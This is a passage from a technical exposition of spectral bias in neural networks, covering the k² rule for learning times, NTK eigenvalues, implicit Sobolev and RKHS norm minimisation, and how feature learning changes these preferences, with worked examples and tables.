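### Does the k² rule hold in practice?

To test the rule, Basri and colleagues trained networks on one wave at a time and counted the passes through the data until the error fell to 5% of its initial value. The distinction between absolute and relative error doesn't matter for a single frequency. The training time grew like k^1.94 for both the two-layer network with bias terms and a network with five hidden layers, and like k^2.11 for a network with ten hidden layers and skip connections. The two deep networks had only 256 units per layer, so the rule seems to hold somewhat outside the limit in which they derived it. Training time grew slightly faster, like k^2.34, for a deep classifier trained with cross-entropy,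 the standard classification loss.

They also show one network learning two waves together, with frequencies 4 and 14. It fits the frequency-4 wave after 50 passes and the whole function after about 22,000. That is a ratio of 440, while the rule gives about 12. They don't report a common error threshold for the two times, so this is a poor test of the exponent. Still, I wouldn't use the rule to predict when a mixed target will look fully learned.

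The penalty on high frequencies is steeper with more inputs. On an ordinary two-dimensional sphere, Basri and colleagues measured exponents between 2.74 and 3.13. In *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning*, Cao, Fang and colleagues studied networks in which both layers train. On a sphere of dimension d, they derived eigenvalues of order at least k^−(d+1) for even degrees k much larger than d. Their network has no bias terms, and the eigenvalues at odd degrees from 3 up are again zero.

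The penalty can become severe when a network has many inputs. The eigenvalues, counted once for each independent harmonic, add up to K(x, x), which does not grow with the number of inputs here. All harmonics of the same degree share one eigenvalue. With 784 inputs, as in MNIST, there are 307,719 independent harmonics of degree 2, so their shared eigenvalue is at most 1/307,719 of the total. If images were spread uniformly over a sphere, a wide network would therefore learn even quadratic functions of the pixels extremely slowly.

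### Uneven data

Real inputs are not evenly spread, and their density ρ appears in the integral that defines the eigenfunctions. Uneven density breaks the symmetry of the circle, so pure waves are no longer eigenfunctions, and the error at one frequency can affect the error at others. Bowman and Montúfar cite later work by Basri's group on shallow ReLU networks with one input, in which the dominant eigenfunctions are still the smoother ones.

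Where the density ρ hardly changes over one wavelength, it can come outside the integral, and a wave of local frequency k decays at a rate of about ρλₖ. Because λₖ is proportional to 1/k², the learning time is roughly proportional to k²/ρ. A region nine times as dense as another would then learn frequency 12 in about the time the sparser one takes to learn frequency 4. The network therefore learns lower frequencies first within each region, but not always across regions. This is one of several cases in which the low-first order is not guaranteed.

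### Finite networks

Real networks have finite width and finite data, so the exponential decay can hold only approximately. Cao and colleagues prove a version for two-layer ReLU networks trained by ordinary gradient descent, with inputs on a sphere and labels between −1 and 1. Take the r eigenfunctions with the largest eigenvalues, and let λ be the smallest eigenvalue in that group. After T steps, with high probability,

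(error within the group) ≤ 2(1 − λ)ᵀ × (size of the labels' part within the group) + ε,

where ε is a tolerance chosen in advance. Both the error and the size are root-mean-square values over the training points. The conditions, leaving out logarithmic factors, are:

- The number of examples must be at least of order ε⁻² times the larger of 1/g² and M⁴r². Here g is the gap between λ and the next eigenvalue down, and M is a bound on the height of the eigenfunctions.
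- The width must be at least a polynomial in T, 1/λ and 1/ε, whose powers the theorem leaves unspecified.
- A factor θ multiplying the network's output must be at most of order ε, which keeps the initial output small, and the step size must be at most of order 1/(mθ²).

The labels can take any values within their bounds, and the network only needs to be wide enough for the chosen group. A network too narrow to fit all the data can therefore still learn the part with large eigenvalues. The inequality guarantees that the network learns this part quickly, but because it is only an upper bound on the error, it does not show that the network learns the rest slowly.

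Bowman and Montúfar close that gap by bounding the distance between the real residual and an idealised one, in which the slow parts do shrink slowly. Their result covers the whole distribution of inputs, not just the training points, and applies to deep fully connected, convolutional and residual networks. It requires an activation function with two continuous derivatives, which excludes ReLU, and assumes that the network's output starts at exactly zero.

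Up to a chosen time T, the squared distance is at most εt², provided the width is at least of order T⁴/ε² and the number of examples is at least of order T²/ε². If T doubles and the final bound stays fixed, ε must shrink by a factor of 4, so the required width grows by a factor of 256 and the required number of examples by a factor of 64. High frequencies take the longest to learn, so the guarantee is weakest for them.

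### The decay of Fourier components

An older explanation does not need the kernel to stay constant. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions with flat boundaries and is linear on each region. Rahaman and colleagues prove that the Fourier transform of such a function, with d inputs and weights θ, has the form

f̃(k) = Σₙ Cₙ(θ, k) 1ₙ(k) / |k|ⁿ⁺¹, n = 0, …, d.

The indicator 1ₙ(k) is 1 if k is perpendicular to some face of dimension d − n, and 0 otherwise, while Cₙ stays bounded as |k| grows. All terms but the last are zero in almost every direction, so the transform decays there like 1/|k|^(d+1). It can decay as slowly as 1/|k|² in directions perpendicular to the boundaries between regions. With one input, this is the 1/k² decay of a function with corners.

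They draw two arguments from the theorem. First, the numerators can't exceed the number of regions times the network's steepest slope, and that slope can't exceed the product of the sizes of the weight matrices. Since gradient descent enlarges the weights only gradually, large high-frequency components can appear only later in training. In their sine-wave experiments, the matrices did grow as the network fitted higher frequencies. Second, differentiating f̃ with respect to a weight slows its decay by at most one power of |k|. So if f̃ falls like 1/|k|^(Δ+1) along some direction, the residual at frequency k changes at a rate of at most order 1/|k|^Δ.

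This limits how fast a network can learn very high frequencies, at any width and with or without a constant kernel. It doesn't establish an order between frequencies 5 and 10, because the constant is unspecified and depends on the weights. Basri and colleagues object that the argument gives no explicit prediction of the speed of convergence. A limit on absolute speed also doesn't determine which component finishes first. With one input, the limit falls like 1/k, but the components of a target with a corner fall like 1/k², so the higher-frequency components are smaller and the limit would allow them to finish earlier.

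*Theory of the Frequency Principle for General Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ma et al., 2019) extended this argument to other activation functions and to the whole course of training. It assumes that the weights stay bounded and that the loss is an average over the full distribution of inputs. For a cutoff frequency F, it bounds the share of the change in squared error that comes from frequencies above F. The bounds below apply to training on the squared loss with an activation function that has p bounded weak derivatives on any finite range.

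| Stage of training | Main condition | Bound on the share above F | Allowed powers m |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Initial, up to a time T | The gradient of the loss has not vanished | C/Fᵐ | 1 to 2p − 1 |
| Intermediate, from T₁ to T₂ | The squared error at least halves | C√(T₂ − T₁)/Fᵐ | 1 to p − 1 |
| Final | The weights converge to a non-degenerate minimum with zero loss | C/Fᵐ | 1 to p − 1 |

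For tanh, p can be arbitrarily large, and the share falls faster than any power of F. For ReLU, p = 1, so there is a bound with m = 1 for the initial stage and no bound for the other two. The non-degeneracy condition for the final stage is also demanding, because it requires the loss to curve upwards in every direction in weight space, and a network with more units than it needs usually has directions in which the loss stays flat.

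Even where the bounds apply, they do not establish spectral bias, because a training process without it could satisfy the same inequalities. In such a process, the error at every frequency shrinks by the same percentage per second, so the share of the improvement above F equals the share of the error above F. For a smooth target and a smooth network, that share already falls like a power of F. The theorems do prove that very high frequencies contribute little to the fall in the loss.

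### The link between the two explanations

Both explanations depend on how smoothly the gradient ∇f(x) varies with x. Let gₖ be the Fourier component of this gradient at frequency k. An error at frequency k moves the weights in proportion to gₖ, and this movement changes the output at frequency k in proportion to gₖ again. So when symmetry keeps the frequencies separate, the eigenvalue for frequency k is the squared size of gₖ. Rahaman and colleagues use the decay of gₖ only once, for the effect of the weights on the output, and treat the movement of the weights as independent of k.

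The exponent 2 comes from the derivative with respect to a first-layer ReLU weight, which jumps when the unit switches on. Its components therefore fall like 1/k and the eigenvalues like 1/k². The derivative with respect to a second-layer weight is the ReLU output, which has a corner instead of a jump. Its components fall like 1/k², which should give eigenvalues of order 1/k⁴.

Macià and Nakamura (2026), in *Mathematical analysis of one-layer neural network with fixed biases*, obtain that rate in a model they can solve exactly. The input is a number between 0 and 1, and the network contains a unit max(0, x − z) for every switching point z in that interval. Gradient descent trains only the output weights and an added straight line. The eigenfunctions oscillate faster as their index j rises, though they are not exact sine waves because the ends of the interval break the symmetry. Their eigenvalues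 fall like 1/j⁴, so after n steps of size ε, training has learned the eigenfunctions up to about j = (εn)^¼. Learning the 16th eigenfunction therefore takes 256 times as many steps as learning the 4th, compared with 16 times as many under the k² rule. The strength of the bias can thus depend heavily on which layers are trained.

### Low frequencies or principal modes?

In the kernel regime, gradient descent favours the eigenfunctions with large eigenvalues, which are low-frequency waves only for certain combinations of kernel and data. *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* goes further and describes spectral bias as a preference for the principal modes of the data, the patterns across examples that account for most of the variation in the inputs. For a set of photographs, one such pattern might be overall brightness, with a high value for each bright picture and a low value for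 each dark one.

The derivation takes the width to infinity first and then the depth. It uses activation functions such as sine and tanh, with initial weights at a critical scale where similarities between inputs are not lost over many layers. In that limit the NTK becomes proportional to the correlation between the network's outputs on pairs of inputs. If the inputs are not too large, this output correlation is close to the correlation between the inputs. The eigenvectors of the kernel are then approximately the principal modes of the normalised data, and gradient descent learns the modes with the most variation first.

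The team's example starts from a single number x and feeds the network many features sin(wx + b), with random phases b and with w drawn from a normal distribution of mean μ and standard deviation σ. The eigenvalue at frequency ω is proportional to

exp(−(ω − μ)²/2σ²) + exp(−(ω + μ)²/2σ²).

With μ = 0, the eigenvalue falls as frequency rises, so the network learns low frequencies first. With μ = 10 and σ = 3, the eigenvalue at ω = 10 is about 130 times the one at ω = 0, so the network would learn a rapid oscillation long before a constant. The team derives this order from the kernel. It also compares the NTK numerically with the correlation matrix in networks at initialisation, and the two agree closely when the initial weight matrices are orthogonal.

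The example rules out a universal preference for low frequencies in x. It is weaker evidence against a preference for low frequencies in the network's inputs, which are the features rather than x. A wave in x with frequency near μ is close to a weighted sum of those features, and a weighted sum of the inputs varies about as slowly as a function of them can. The flower-shaped curves of Rahaman and colleagues had a similar effect.

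Principal modes can order functions that are all linear in the inputs, which frequency alone can't do. This ordering would explain why networks trained on CIFAR-10 most readily learned functions that vary along the low image frequencies, where photographs differ most. It is also consistent with the kernels that Bowman and Montúfar computed on batches of MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, which have a few very large eigenvalues followed by a long tail of small ones.

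But principal modes cannot replace the frequency account, as the circle shows. Its points have two coordinates, cos θ and sin θ, so the correlation between inputs is cos(θ − θ′), and the only frequency with a nonzero eigenvalue is 1. The principal modes therefore don't explain why the network learns frequency 4 before frequency 16. That order comes from the network's nonlinear response to its inputs, which is the part of the kernel that the approximation drops. For ReLU networks, the corner in the kernel determines the order.

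## When does training select a function of small Sobolev norm?

In the kernel regime, gradient descent converges to the function that fits the training data and whose difference from the initial function has the smallest norm in the reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS) of the NTK. This norm is built from the same NTK eigenvalues that set the speed of learning, and the RKHS is the set of functions for which it is finite. For ReLU networks, the RKHS norm equals a Sobolev norm up to constant factors. The order of the Sobolev norm depends on the number of inputs, the activation function and which layers account for most of the learning.

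### The closest fit

In the kernel regime, a network stays close to its linear approximation around the initial weights θ₀:

f(x) ≈ f₀(x) + w · ∇f₀(x)

Here f₀ is the initial function, ∇f₀(x) is its gradient with respect to the weights, and w = θ − θ₀ is the change in the weights. The gradient is fixed at its initial value, so the model is linear in w. The proof has three steps.

1. Each gradient step adds a weighted sum of the training gradients ∇f₀(xᵢ) to w. Since w starts at zero, it is always such a sum.
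2. If the N training gradients are linearly independent and the steps are small enough, the squared loss falls to zero. Call the final weight change ŵ.
3. Let w′ be any other weight change that fits the data. Both changes give the same outputs on the training points, so the difference v = w′ − ŵ is orthogonal to every training gradient and therefore to ŵ. By Pythagoras, |w′|² = |ŵ|² + |v|².

So among the weights that fit the training data, gradient descent ends at the ones closest to where it started. Jin and Montúfar (2020), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Mean Squared Error Regression*, build on this result, which they credit to Gunasekar and colleagues and to Zhang and colleagues.

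To turn this into a statement about functions, define the RKHS norm of g as the length of the shortest w for which g(x) = w · ∇f₀(x). Gradient descent then minimises the RKHS norm of f − f₀ among all fits. Only the inner products of the gradients matter here, and those inner products are the kernel,

K(x, x′) = Σᵢ λᵢ φᵢ(x) φᵢ(x′).

A model with one weight for each feature √λᵢ φᵢ has the same kernel. In that model, producing a coefficient cᵢ on the eigenfunction φᵢ takes a weight of cᵢ/√λᵢ, so

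‖g‖² = Σᵢ cᵢ²/λᵢ.

If λ = 1/k² at frequency k, a wave of frequency 16 adds 256 times as much to the squared norm as a wave of the same amplitude at frequency 1.

As long as the data density ρ is positive throughout the domain, it affects the order of learning but not the norm, because the shortest w does not depend on ρ.

The final function also has an explicit form, f₀(x) + Σᵢ αᵢK(x, xᵢ), with one coefficient αᵢ for each of the N training examples. These coefficients solve N linear equations. For fixed training inputs, the functions that training can produce therefore form an N-dimensional space, however many weights the network has.

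The same argument works when the loss enforces other linear equations instead of data points. Assuming the kernel regime, Ghosh and colleagues use it to describe the physically correct solutions of their problem as the smoothest functions that satisfy the constraints, where "smoothest" means smallest in RKHS norm.

### From eigenvalues to a Sobolev norm

On the circle, the eigenfunctions are waves. The squared RKHS norm is Σ|cₖ|²/λₖ, and the squared Sobolev norm of order s is Σ(1 + k²)ˢ|cₖ|². The two norms are equal if λₖ = (1 + k²)⁻ˢ. If λₖ only stays between two fixed positive multiples of (1 + k²)⁻ˢ, the norms are equivalent, meaning each is at most a constant times the other.

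For ReLU networks on the circle, λₖ decays like 1/k², so s = 1. Ganguli and Constantinescu (2026) state this in *A Function-Space Dichotomy for Compositional Learning* for networks with biases and any fixed depth D of at least 2, where the eigenvalues lie between constant multiples of D²/k². The factor D² rescales the whole norm, so it does not change which function minimises it.

The eigenvalues λₖ that Basri and colleagues derived for a two-layer network with biases are proportional to 1/(1 + k²) to within a factor of about 4.5. Up to a common factor, the product λₖ(1 + k²) is largest at k = 1, where it is about 0.45, and approaches 0.10 at high frequencies. If the network starts at zero, the theorem therefore guarantees that the Sobolev norm of the trained function is at most √(0.45/0.10) ≈ 2.1 times the smallest value that any fit can have.

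On the d-dimensional sphere Sᵈ, the degree l of a spherical harmonic corresponds to frequency. Holzmüller and Schölpple (2026) state in *Beyond ReLU* that a kernel's RKHS norm is equivalent to the Sobolev norm of order s exactly when the kernel's eigenvalues stay between two positive multiples of (l + 1)⁻²ˢ. For ReLU, the eigenvalues decay like l^−(d+1), so s = (d + 1)/2.

The rule requires s to be greater than d/2. At or below that order, a spike of almost zero norm can pass through any data point, so the smallest-norm fit is not well defined. For ReLU networks, s exceeds this threshold by exactly one half in every dimension.

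Two papers established the result for deep ReLU networks. Bietti and Bach (2020), in *Deep Equals Shallow for ReLU Networks in Kernel Regimes*, showed that the rate at which the kernel's eigenvalues decay depends on how the kernel behaves where two inputs coincide or lie opposite each other. Adding ReLU layers preserves the kernel's corner where inputs coincide, so depth changes the constants in the decay rate but not its exponent. Chen and Xu (2020), in *Deep Neural Tangent Kernel and Laplace Kernel Have the Same RKHS*, proved that the NTK of a ReLU network with biases and any number of hidden layers has the same RKHS on the sphere as the Laplace kernel exp(−c|x − x′|).

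Bietti and Bach also compared these kernels on MNIST. NTKs with two to five layers reached test accuracies between 98.46% and 98.53%, and the Laplace kernel reached 98.39%. This is evidence that the norms have similar effects, but it doesn't test what gradient descent selects, because they penalized the norm explicitly and tuned the strength of the penalty.

Most data do not lie on a sphere. *On Generalization in Bilevel Least Squares with Overparameterized Neural Networks* (El Khoury, Vaiter and colleagues, 2026) proves the equivalence for two-layer ReLU networks on bounded regions such as intervals and cubes. The Sobolev order is (p + 1)/2 for p inputs, which is 1 for a single input. The proof treats a unit with a bias and input x as a unit with no bias and input (x, 1). Rescaling (x, 1) to length 1 places every input on one half of a sphere. A two-layer kernel without biases lacks the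 odd frequencies from 3 up, but they are not needed on a half-sphere, because any function there extends to an even function on the whole sphere.

### Other activation functions

Holzmüller and Schölpple extend the result to activation functions that are smooth everywhere except at zero. Let m be the order of the lowest derivative that jumps at zero. For ReLU, m = 1, because its slope jumps from 0 to 1. For CELU, a rounded version of ReLU, m = 2, because its slope is continuous but its second derivative jumps. If m is at least 1 and finite, the Sobolev order on Sᵈ is d/2 + m − ½ when all layers train.

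| Activation | m | Order, all layers trained | Order, output layer only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU, leaky ReLU, SELU | 1 | (d + 1)/2 | (d + 3)/2 |
| CELU | 2 | (d + 3)/2 | (d + 5)/2 |
| max(0, x)³ | 3 | (d + 5)/2 | (d + 7)/2 |
| tanh, sigmoid, GELU, softplus | infinite | above every order | above every order |

These orders hold for networks with biases. For the last column, the biases must also start at random values. Deeper networks don't need biases if the activation is neither even nor odd. Without biases, a two-layer CELU network has a higher order for the even part of a function than for the odd part, and a tanh network of any depth can represent only odd functions.

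For the infinitely smooth activations in the last row, the eigenvalues fall faster than any power of l. A finite RKHS norm then implies a finite Sobolev norm of every order, but the converse is false. Suppose, for illustration, that λₖ = exp(−k). A wave of frequency 20 then adds about 485 million times its squared amplitude to the squared RKHS norm, compared with 401 times to the squared Sobolev norm of order 1 and 160,801 times to the squared norm of order 2. The bound "at most 2.1 times the smallest value" requires inequalities in both directions, so it has no counterpart here. Training a wide tanh or GELU network therefore produces a function that is smooth in a stronger sense but need not come close to minimising any particular Sobolev norm.

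Polynomial activations give kernels with only finitely many nonzero eigenvalues, so the network can represent only polynomials up to a certain degree and cannot fit arbitrary data.

### Training only the output layer

If the hidden weights stay fixed, the eigenvalues on the circle fall like 1/k⁴ instead of 1/k², so the order rises by one. In *Integral Representations of Sobolev Spaces via ReLU^k Activation Function*, Liu, Mao and Xu (2025) prove the corresponding result on bounded regions. They write a function as a continuous sum of ReLU units and show that the smallest root-mean-square output weight needed is equivalent to the Sobolev norm of order (d + 3)/2, where d is now the number of inputs, so the order is 2 for one input.

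A direct calculation for one input shows where the second derivative comes from. Take n hidden units of slope +1 or −1 whose switching points have density p(x), and let training change the output weight of a unit that switches at x by β(x)/n. Each unit adds a corner to the output at its switching point, so the function g that training adds has

g″(x) = p(x) β(x).

The sum of the squared weight changes is approximately

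(1/n) ∫ β(x)² p(x) dx = (1/n) ∫ g″(x)² / p(x) dx.

Gradient descent makes this sum as small as the data allow, so it adds as little curvature as possible. It concentrates the curvature where many units switch, because each unit has to change less there.

Jin and Montúfar prove the general version for a ReLU network with one input and one hidden layer of n units. With high probability, the trained network stays within order n^−½ of the function g that fits the data and minimises

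∫ (g″(x) − f₀″(x))² / ζ(x) dx.

The function ζ(x) is the density of switching points at x times the mean squared slope of the units that switch there. The theorem applies after a suitable straight line is subtracted from the data, because straight lines have zero second derivative but the network must still use its weights to produce them. Jin and Montúfar find that the description also holds approximately for the original data, and in their experiments the gap between the network and the prediction shrank at the stated rate.

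The distribution of the initial weights and biases determines ζ. If they are drawn from uniform distributions and the range of biases is wide enough, ζ is constant over the data. The minimiser is then the natural cubic spline if the initial function is zero. This spline is made of cubic pieces that join with matching slope and curvature, and it has zero curvature at both ends. Normally distributed weights and biases of equal variance give 1/ζ proportional to (1 + x²)². Curvature at x = 2 is then penalised 25 times as heavily as curvature at 0, so the trained function bends mostly near the origin.

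With d inputs and suitable initial weights, the minimised quantity is a Sobolev seminorm of order (d + 3)/2. The solution again has an explicit form, a linear function plus a weighted sum of the cubed distances |x − xⱼ|³ to the training points.

### Why the two orders do not conflict

Jin and Montúfar train every weight in their network, yet for one-dimensional inputs they find a Sobolev norm of order 2, while the NTK result gives order 1. The difference comes from the scaling of the weights.

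Jin and Montúfar use the standard parametrisation, in which the output weights start at a size of about 1/√n. The output's derivative is then of order 1 with respect to each output weight but only of order 1/√n with respect to each hidden weight. The kernel sums the products of these derivatives over all n units, so the output layer contributes order n and the hidden layer order 1. If all weights share one learning rate, training the hidden layer hardly affects the learned function. For the linearised network, Jin and Montúfar prove that training every weight and training only the output weights give functions within order 1/n of each other throughout training.

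The NTK parametrisation instead puts a fixed factor 1/√n in front of the sum over units and initialises the output weights at a size of about 1. Both layers then contribute to the kernel with equal weight. At high frequencies, the hidden layer's eigenvalues, of order 1/k², are much larger than the output layer's, of order 1/k⁴, so training prefers a small Sobolev norm of order 1. A wide ReLU network can therefore prefer a small norm of order 1 or 2 depending on its parametrisation, even though the parametrisation doesn't affect which functions it can represent.

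### Three data points

The data (0, 0), (½, 1) and (1, 0) show how much the order of the norm matters. The fit with the smallest ∫(f′)² is the tent, two line segments that meet at the middle point. Any fit must rise by 1 over the first half of the interval, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality its squared slope integrates to at least 1²/½ = 2 there. The fall over the second half also contributes at least 2, and the tent attains the minimum total of 4.

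The fit with the smallest ∫(f″)² is the natural cubic spline s, which equals 3x − 4x³ up to x = ½ and mirrors that curve afterwards. Any other fit has the form s + h, where h is zero at the three points. Integrating by parts gives ∫s″h″ = 0, because s″ is zero at both ends and s‴ is constant on each half. The other fit's integral therefore exceeds the spline's by ∫(h″)².

The kernel that El Khoury and colleagues use for a two-layer ReLU network with both layers training gives a third fit. For one input it simplifies to

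K(x, x′) = (1 + xx′)(1 − |arctan x − arctan x′|/π) + |x − x′|/2π + 1.

Solving the three equations for the coefficients gives α ≈ (−5.13, 10.38, −5.13).

| Fit | Height at x = ¼ | ∫(f′)² | ∫(f″)² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tent | 0.50 | 4 | infinite |
| Infinitely wide network, NTK scaling | 0.54 | 4.03 | infinite |
| Natural cubic spline | 0.69 | 4.8 | 48 |

With NTK scaling, the network ends at a slightly rounded tent, whose slope still drops abruptly by 3.3 at the middle point, compared with 4 for the exact tent. With the standard parametrisation and uniform initial weights, the same architecture would end close to the spline. The tent and the spline are smooth by different measures. The integral of the squared first derivative is 20% larger for the spline, but the tent's second-derivative norm is infinite because of its corner.

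### The limits of equivalence

The network with NTK scaling came close to the tent here, but an equivalent norm can have a very different minimiser. For example, the norms defined by ∫f² + ∫(f′)² and 100∫f² + ∫(f′)² differ by at most a factor of 10. For the same three data points, the fit that minimises the first norm has height 0.48 at x = ¼, almost the same as the tent. The fit that minimises the second has height 0.08 there, so it is a narrow spike around the middle point.

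The constants in the equivalence become enormous when the input has many dimensions. If MNIST images were rescaled to length 1, they would lie on a sphere with d = 783, and the ReLU order would be 392. The squared Sobolev norm of that order gives a linear function 2⁷⁸⁴ ≈ 10²³⁶ times the weight of a constant. For a two-layer ReLU network with biases, the eigenvalues of constant and linear functions differ by a factor of less than 2,000, so the constants in the equivalence span more than 230 orders of magnitude. The theorem correctly identifies which functions have a finite norm, but it is almost no help in predicting which of two simple functions training would select.

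The equivalence can also fail to describe the network itself. A finite ReLU network has corners, so its Sobolev norm is infinite at order 3/2 and above, and the theorem's order (d + 1)/2 is at least 3/2 when d ≥ 2. The smooth function in the theorem is then the infinite-width limit, which the finite network approximates in its values but not in that norm. The same limitation applies to Jin and Montúfar's result, since every network they train is piecewise linear and has infinite squared curvature.

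### The conditions

The theorem for networks requires several conditions, and common training set-ups break some of them.

- The network must be wide enough for its kernel to stay nearly constant. Proofs can demand extreme widths: one condition in the error bound of El Khoury and colleagues is a width of at least N¹²(ln N)¹², about 10³² for 100 examples. Jin and Montúfar's experiments show a close match at ordinary widths.
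- The scaling must let the function change while each weight barely moves. Dividing the sum over units by n instead of √n allows the hidden layer to change substantially. Even within the kernel regime, the relative scale of the layers determines the order of the norm.
- The initial function must be zero for the norm to apply to the trained function itself. El Khoury and colleagues achieve this by pairing every hidden unit with a copy whose output weight has the opposite sign. Without such a step, any roughness in the initial function that the data don't correct remains after training. Holzmüller and Schölpple show that an infinitely wide ReLU network on the circle typically starts with a finite Sobolev norm only at orders below 3/2. If only its output layer then trains, the change has the smallest available norm of order 2, up to constants, but the trained function has an infinite one.
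- The loss must have a minimum at finite weights, as the squared loss does. Cross-entropy has none when the model can classify every example correctly, so the weights keep growing. For linear models in that situation, Jin and Montúfar cite a result by Soudry and colleagues that gradient descent approaches the classifier with the widest margin between the classes.
- The optimiser must keep the weight change a weighted sum of training gradients. Gradient descent on random batches still does this, but Adam rescales the step for each weight separately and generally does not.
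- Training must continue until the loss reaches zero. Before that point, patterns with small eigenvalues are still missing from the fit, and at that point the network has fitted any noise in the labels too.

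## Does the preference survive when the network learns features?

Feature learning changes the preference for smooth functions but does not remove it. When the hidden layers adapt to the data, gradient descent may not end at the fit with the smallest Sobolev norm. Fits with small weights instead have a small total absolute second derivative, which allows a few sharp kinks. Large training steps also limit how steep or bent the final function can be, but mainly where there are many training examples.

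The proof of the minimum-norm theorem relies on every gradient step adding a linear combination of the same N training gradients to the weights. When the network learns features, these gradients change as the weights move, so the proof no longer applies. The NTK changes too, so there is no fixed kernel whose norm training could minimise.

A single hidden unit shows the difference. Suppose the unit contributes v·w·max(0, x − b) to the output, where v and w are trainable and the switching point b is fixed. The product c = vw is the size of its kink, the jump in slope at b. If g is the rate at which the loss falls as c grows, gradient descent with very small steps gives

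dc/dt = (v² + w²) g.

The factor v² + w² measures the unit's contribution to the NTK. In the kernel regime, this factor stays close to its initial value. If v and w start out small and equal, they stay equal, so the factor is 2c and the kink grows at a rate proportional to its own size.

Suppose two such units start at c = 0.001, with g held at 1 for one and at 0.5 for the other. When the faster kink reaches 1, the slower one has reached only 0.03. With a constant kernel, it would have reached about 0.5. Small initial weights therefore tend to produce a few large kinks, while the kernel regime spreads the change over many units.

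### Total variation

In *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?*, Savarese, Evron and colleagues (2019) worked out how large a network's weights must be to produce a given function. Their network has one input and one hidden layer with an unlimited number of ReLU units. They measured the size of the weights as half the sum of their squares, excluding biases.

Doubling a unit's input weight w and bias while halving its output weight v leaves the function unchanged but alters the cost. The cheapest choice has |v| = |w|, where ½(v² + w²) equals |vw|, the size of the unit's kink. The cheapest network for a function therefore costs as much as all its kinks together. For a function that bends gradually, the sum becomes

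∫ |f″(x)| dx,

which is the total variation of the slope. Because straight lines also need weights, the exact cost is the larger of this integral and |f′(−∞) + f′(+∞)|.

When only the output layer trains, the corresponding penalty is a weighted integral of (f″)². A sharp kink makes this penalty infinite because f″ is squared, whereas the total variation of the slope is the same whether the slope changes abruptly or gradually. For example, any fit to the data (0, 0), (1, 2), (2, 2) and (3, 0) must have a slope of at least 2 somewhere in the first interval and at most −2 somewhere in the last, so the total variation of its slope is at least 4.

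| Fit | Height at x = 1.5 | ∫(f′)² | ∫\|f″\| | ∫(f″)² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Straight lines between the points | 2 | 8 | 4 | infinite |
| Outer lines extended to a single peak | 3 | 12 | 4 | infinite |
| Outer lines joined by a parabola | 2.5 | 9.3 | 4 | 16 |
| Natural cubic spline | 2.3 | 8.7 | 4.8 | 9.6 |

The straight lines minimize the first-derivative seminorm, and the spline minimizes the second-derivative seminorm. The spline has a higher total variation than the other three fits, which are tied.

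Savarese and colleagues prove that connecting the data points with straight lines always attains the minimum cost, given suitable slopes outside the data. They also trained two networks, with 20 and 100 hidden units, on ten points with a very small penalty on the weights. Both reached the minimum cost of 4.35 but learned different functions. The theorem covers fits with the smallest possible weights and fits trained with such a penalty, but it does not prove that gradient descent finds these fits without the penalty.

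### Many inputs

Ongie, Willett and colleagues (2019), in *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets*, extended the result to d inputs. Their cost uses the integral of f over each flat slice of the input space, which is a line for two inputs and a plane for three. For smooth functions of an odd number of inputs, they differentiate this integral d + 1 times with respect to the slice's position, then integrate the absolute value of that derivative over all positions and directions. The cost equals this final integral up to a constant factor and does not depend on any linear part of f.

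No kernel has this cost as its RKHS norm. Every RKHS norm, like every Sobolev norm of the kind used so far, satisfies the parallelogram law

‖f + g‖² + ‖f − g‖² = 2‖f‖² + 2‖g‖².

Two ReLU units with unit weights and non-parallel directions each have norm 1, while their sum and their difference each have norm 2. The left side of the parallelogram law, ‖f + g‖² + ‖f − g‖², is then 8, and the right side, 2‖f‖² + 2‖g‖², is 4.

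A function can have a small norm of one kind and an infinite norm of the other. With two or more inputs, a single ReLU unit whose corner crosses the data region has an infinite RKHS norm under the ReLU NTK, but its new norm is 1. The new norm still penalises narrow spikes, since halving a bump's width at the same height doubles it. The new norm also depends on the network's depth. Ongie and colleagues show that a pyramid over a diamond-shaped base in the plane has an infinite norm with one hidden layer, although a network with two hidden layers can produce it exactly.

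### Compositional targets

Some functions oscillate rapidly but are easy to build by composition, where each layer applies a simple function to the previous layer's output. Ganguli and Constantinescu (July 2026) give the example of a sawtooth with 2^(L−1) teeth, built by applying the same tent-shaped function L times. Each application adds at most 6 to the total complexity, summed over layers. With L = 12, the sawtooth has 2,048 teeth and a complexity of at most 72. Its squared RKHS norm under the NTK, however, grows like 4^L.

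They conclude that regression with the NTK needs at least on the order of 4^L examples, while the best possible method needs at most on the order of L⁴, up to logarithms. The 4^L figure is doubtful, because the proof takes a lower bound for the hardest function of a given norm and applies it to the sawtooth. With one input, NTK regression nearly joins the data points with straight lines, so a fixed number of examples per tooth should be enough for a given accuracy. That suggests it needs closer to 2^L examples, which is still exponential in L.

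Trained networks did not learn the sawtooth either, although a compact solution existed. From about L = 5, every configuration that Ganguli and Constantinescu tried, including deeper and wider networks and several optimisers, ended no better than a constant function.

Training did succeed on a different target, the product of four of the 30 inputs, each of which is +1 or −1. The team used Adam and a small weight penalty to train a network with one hidden layer of 512 ReLU units.

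| Inputs | Inputs in the product | Examples | NTK test error | Network test error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 3 | 5,000 | 0.76 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 30 | 4 | 5,000 | 1.07 | 2.8 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 30 | 4 | 10,000 | 1.01 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 50 | 4 | 5,000 | 1.09 | 6.8 × 10⁻² |

Always predicting zero would also give an error of 1. The norm defined by Ongie and colleagues suggests why the network does so much better. The product of four such inputs depends only on their sum, and it alternates between 1 and −1 as the sum goes from −4 to 4 in steps of 2. A zigzag function of the sum with three kinks reproduces the product, and its norm is 12 however many irrelevant inputs there are. The squared RKHS norm grows like the fourth power of the number of inputs, which is 810,000 for 30 inputs.

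The advantage does not extend to smooth targets. For cosines with up to five half-cycles, the gap between the methods did not grow with frequency. With 5,000 examples, NTK regression was more accurate than a wide network, with an error of about 10⁻¹¹ against 10⁻⁷. Feature learning helps when the target suits the network's structure better than it suits the kernel. Because the networks were trained with a weight penalty, these experiments do not show how much of the advantage comes from gradient descent alone.

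### Step size and the Sobolev seminorm

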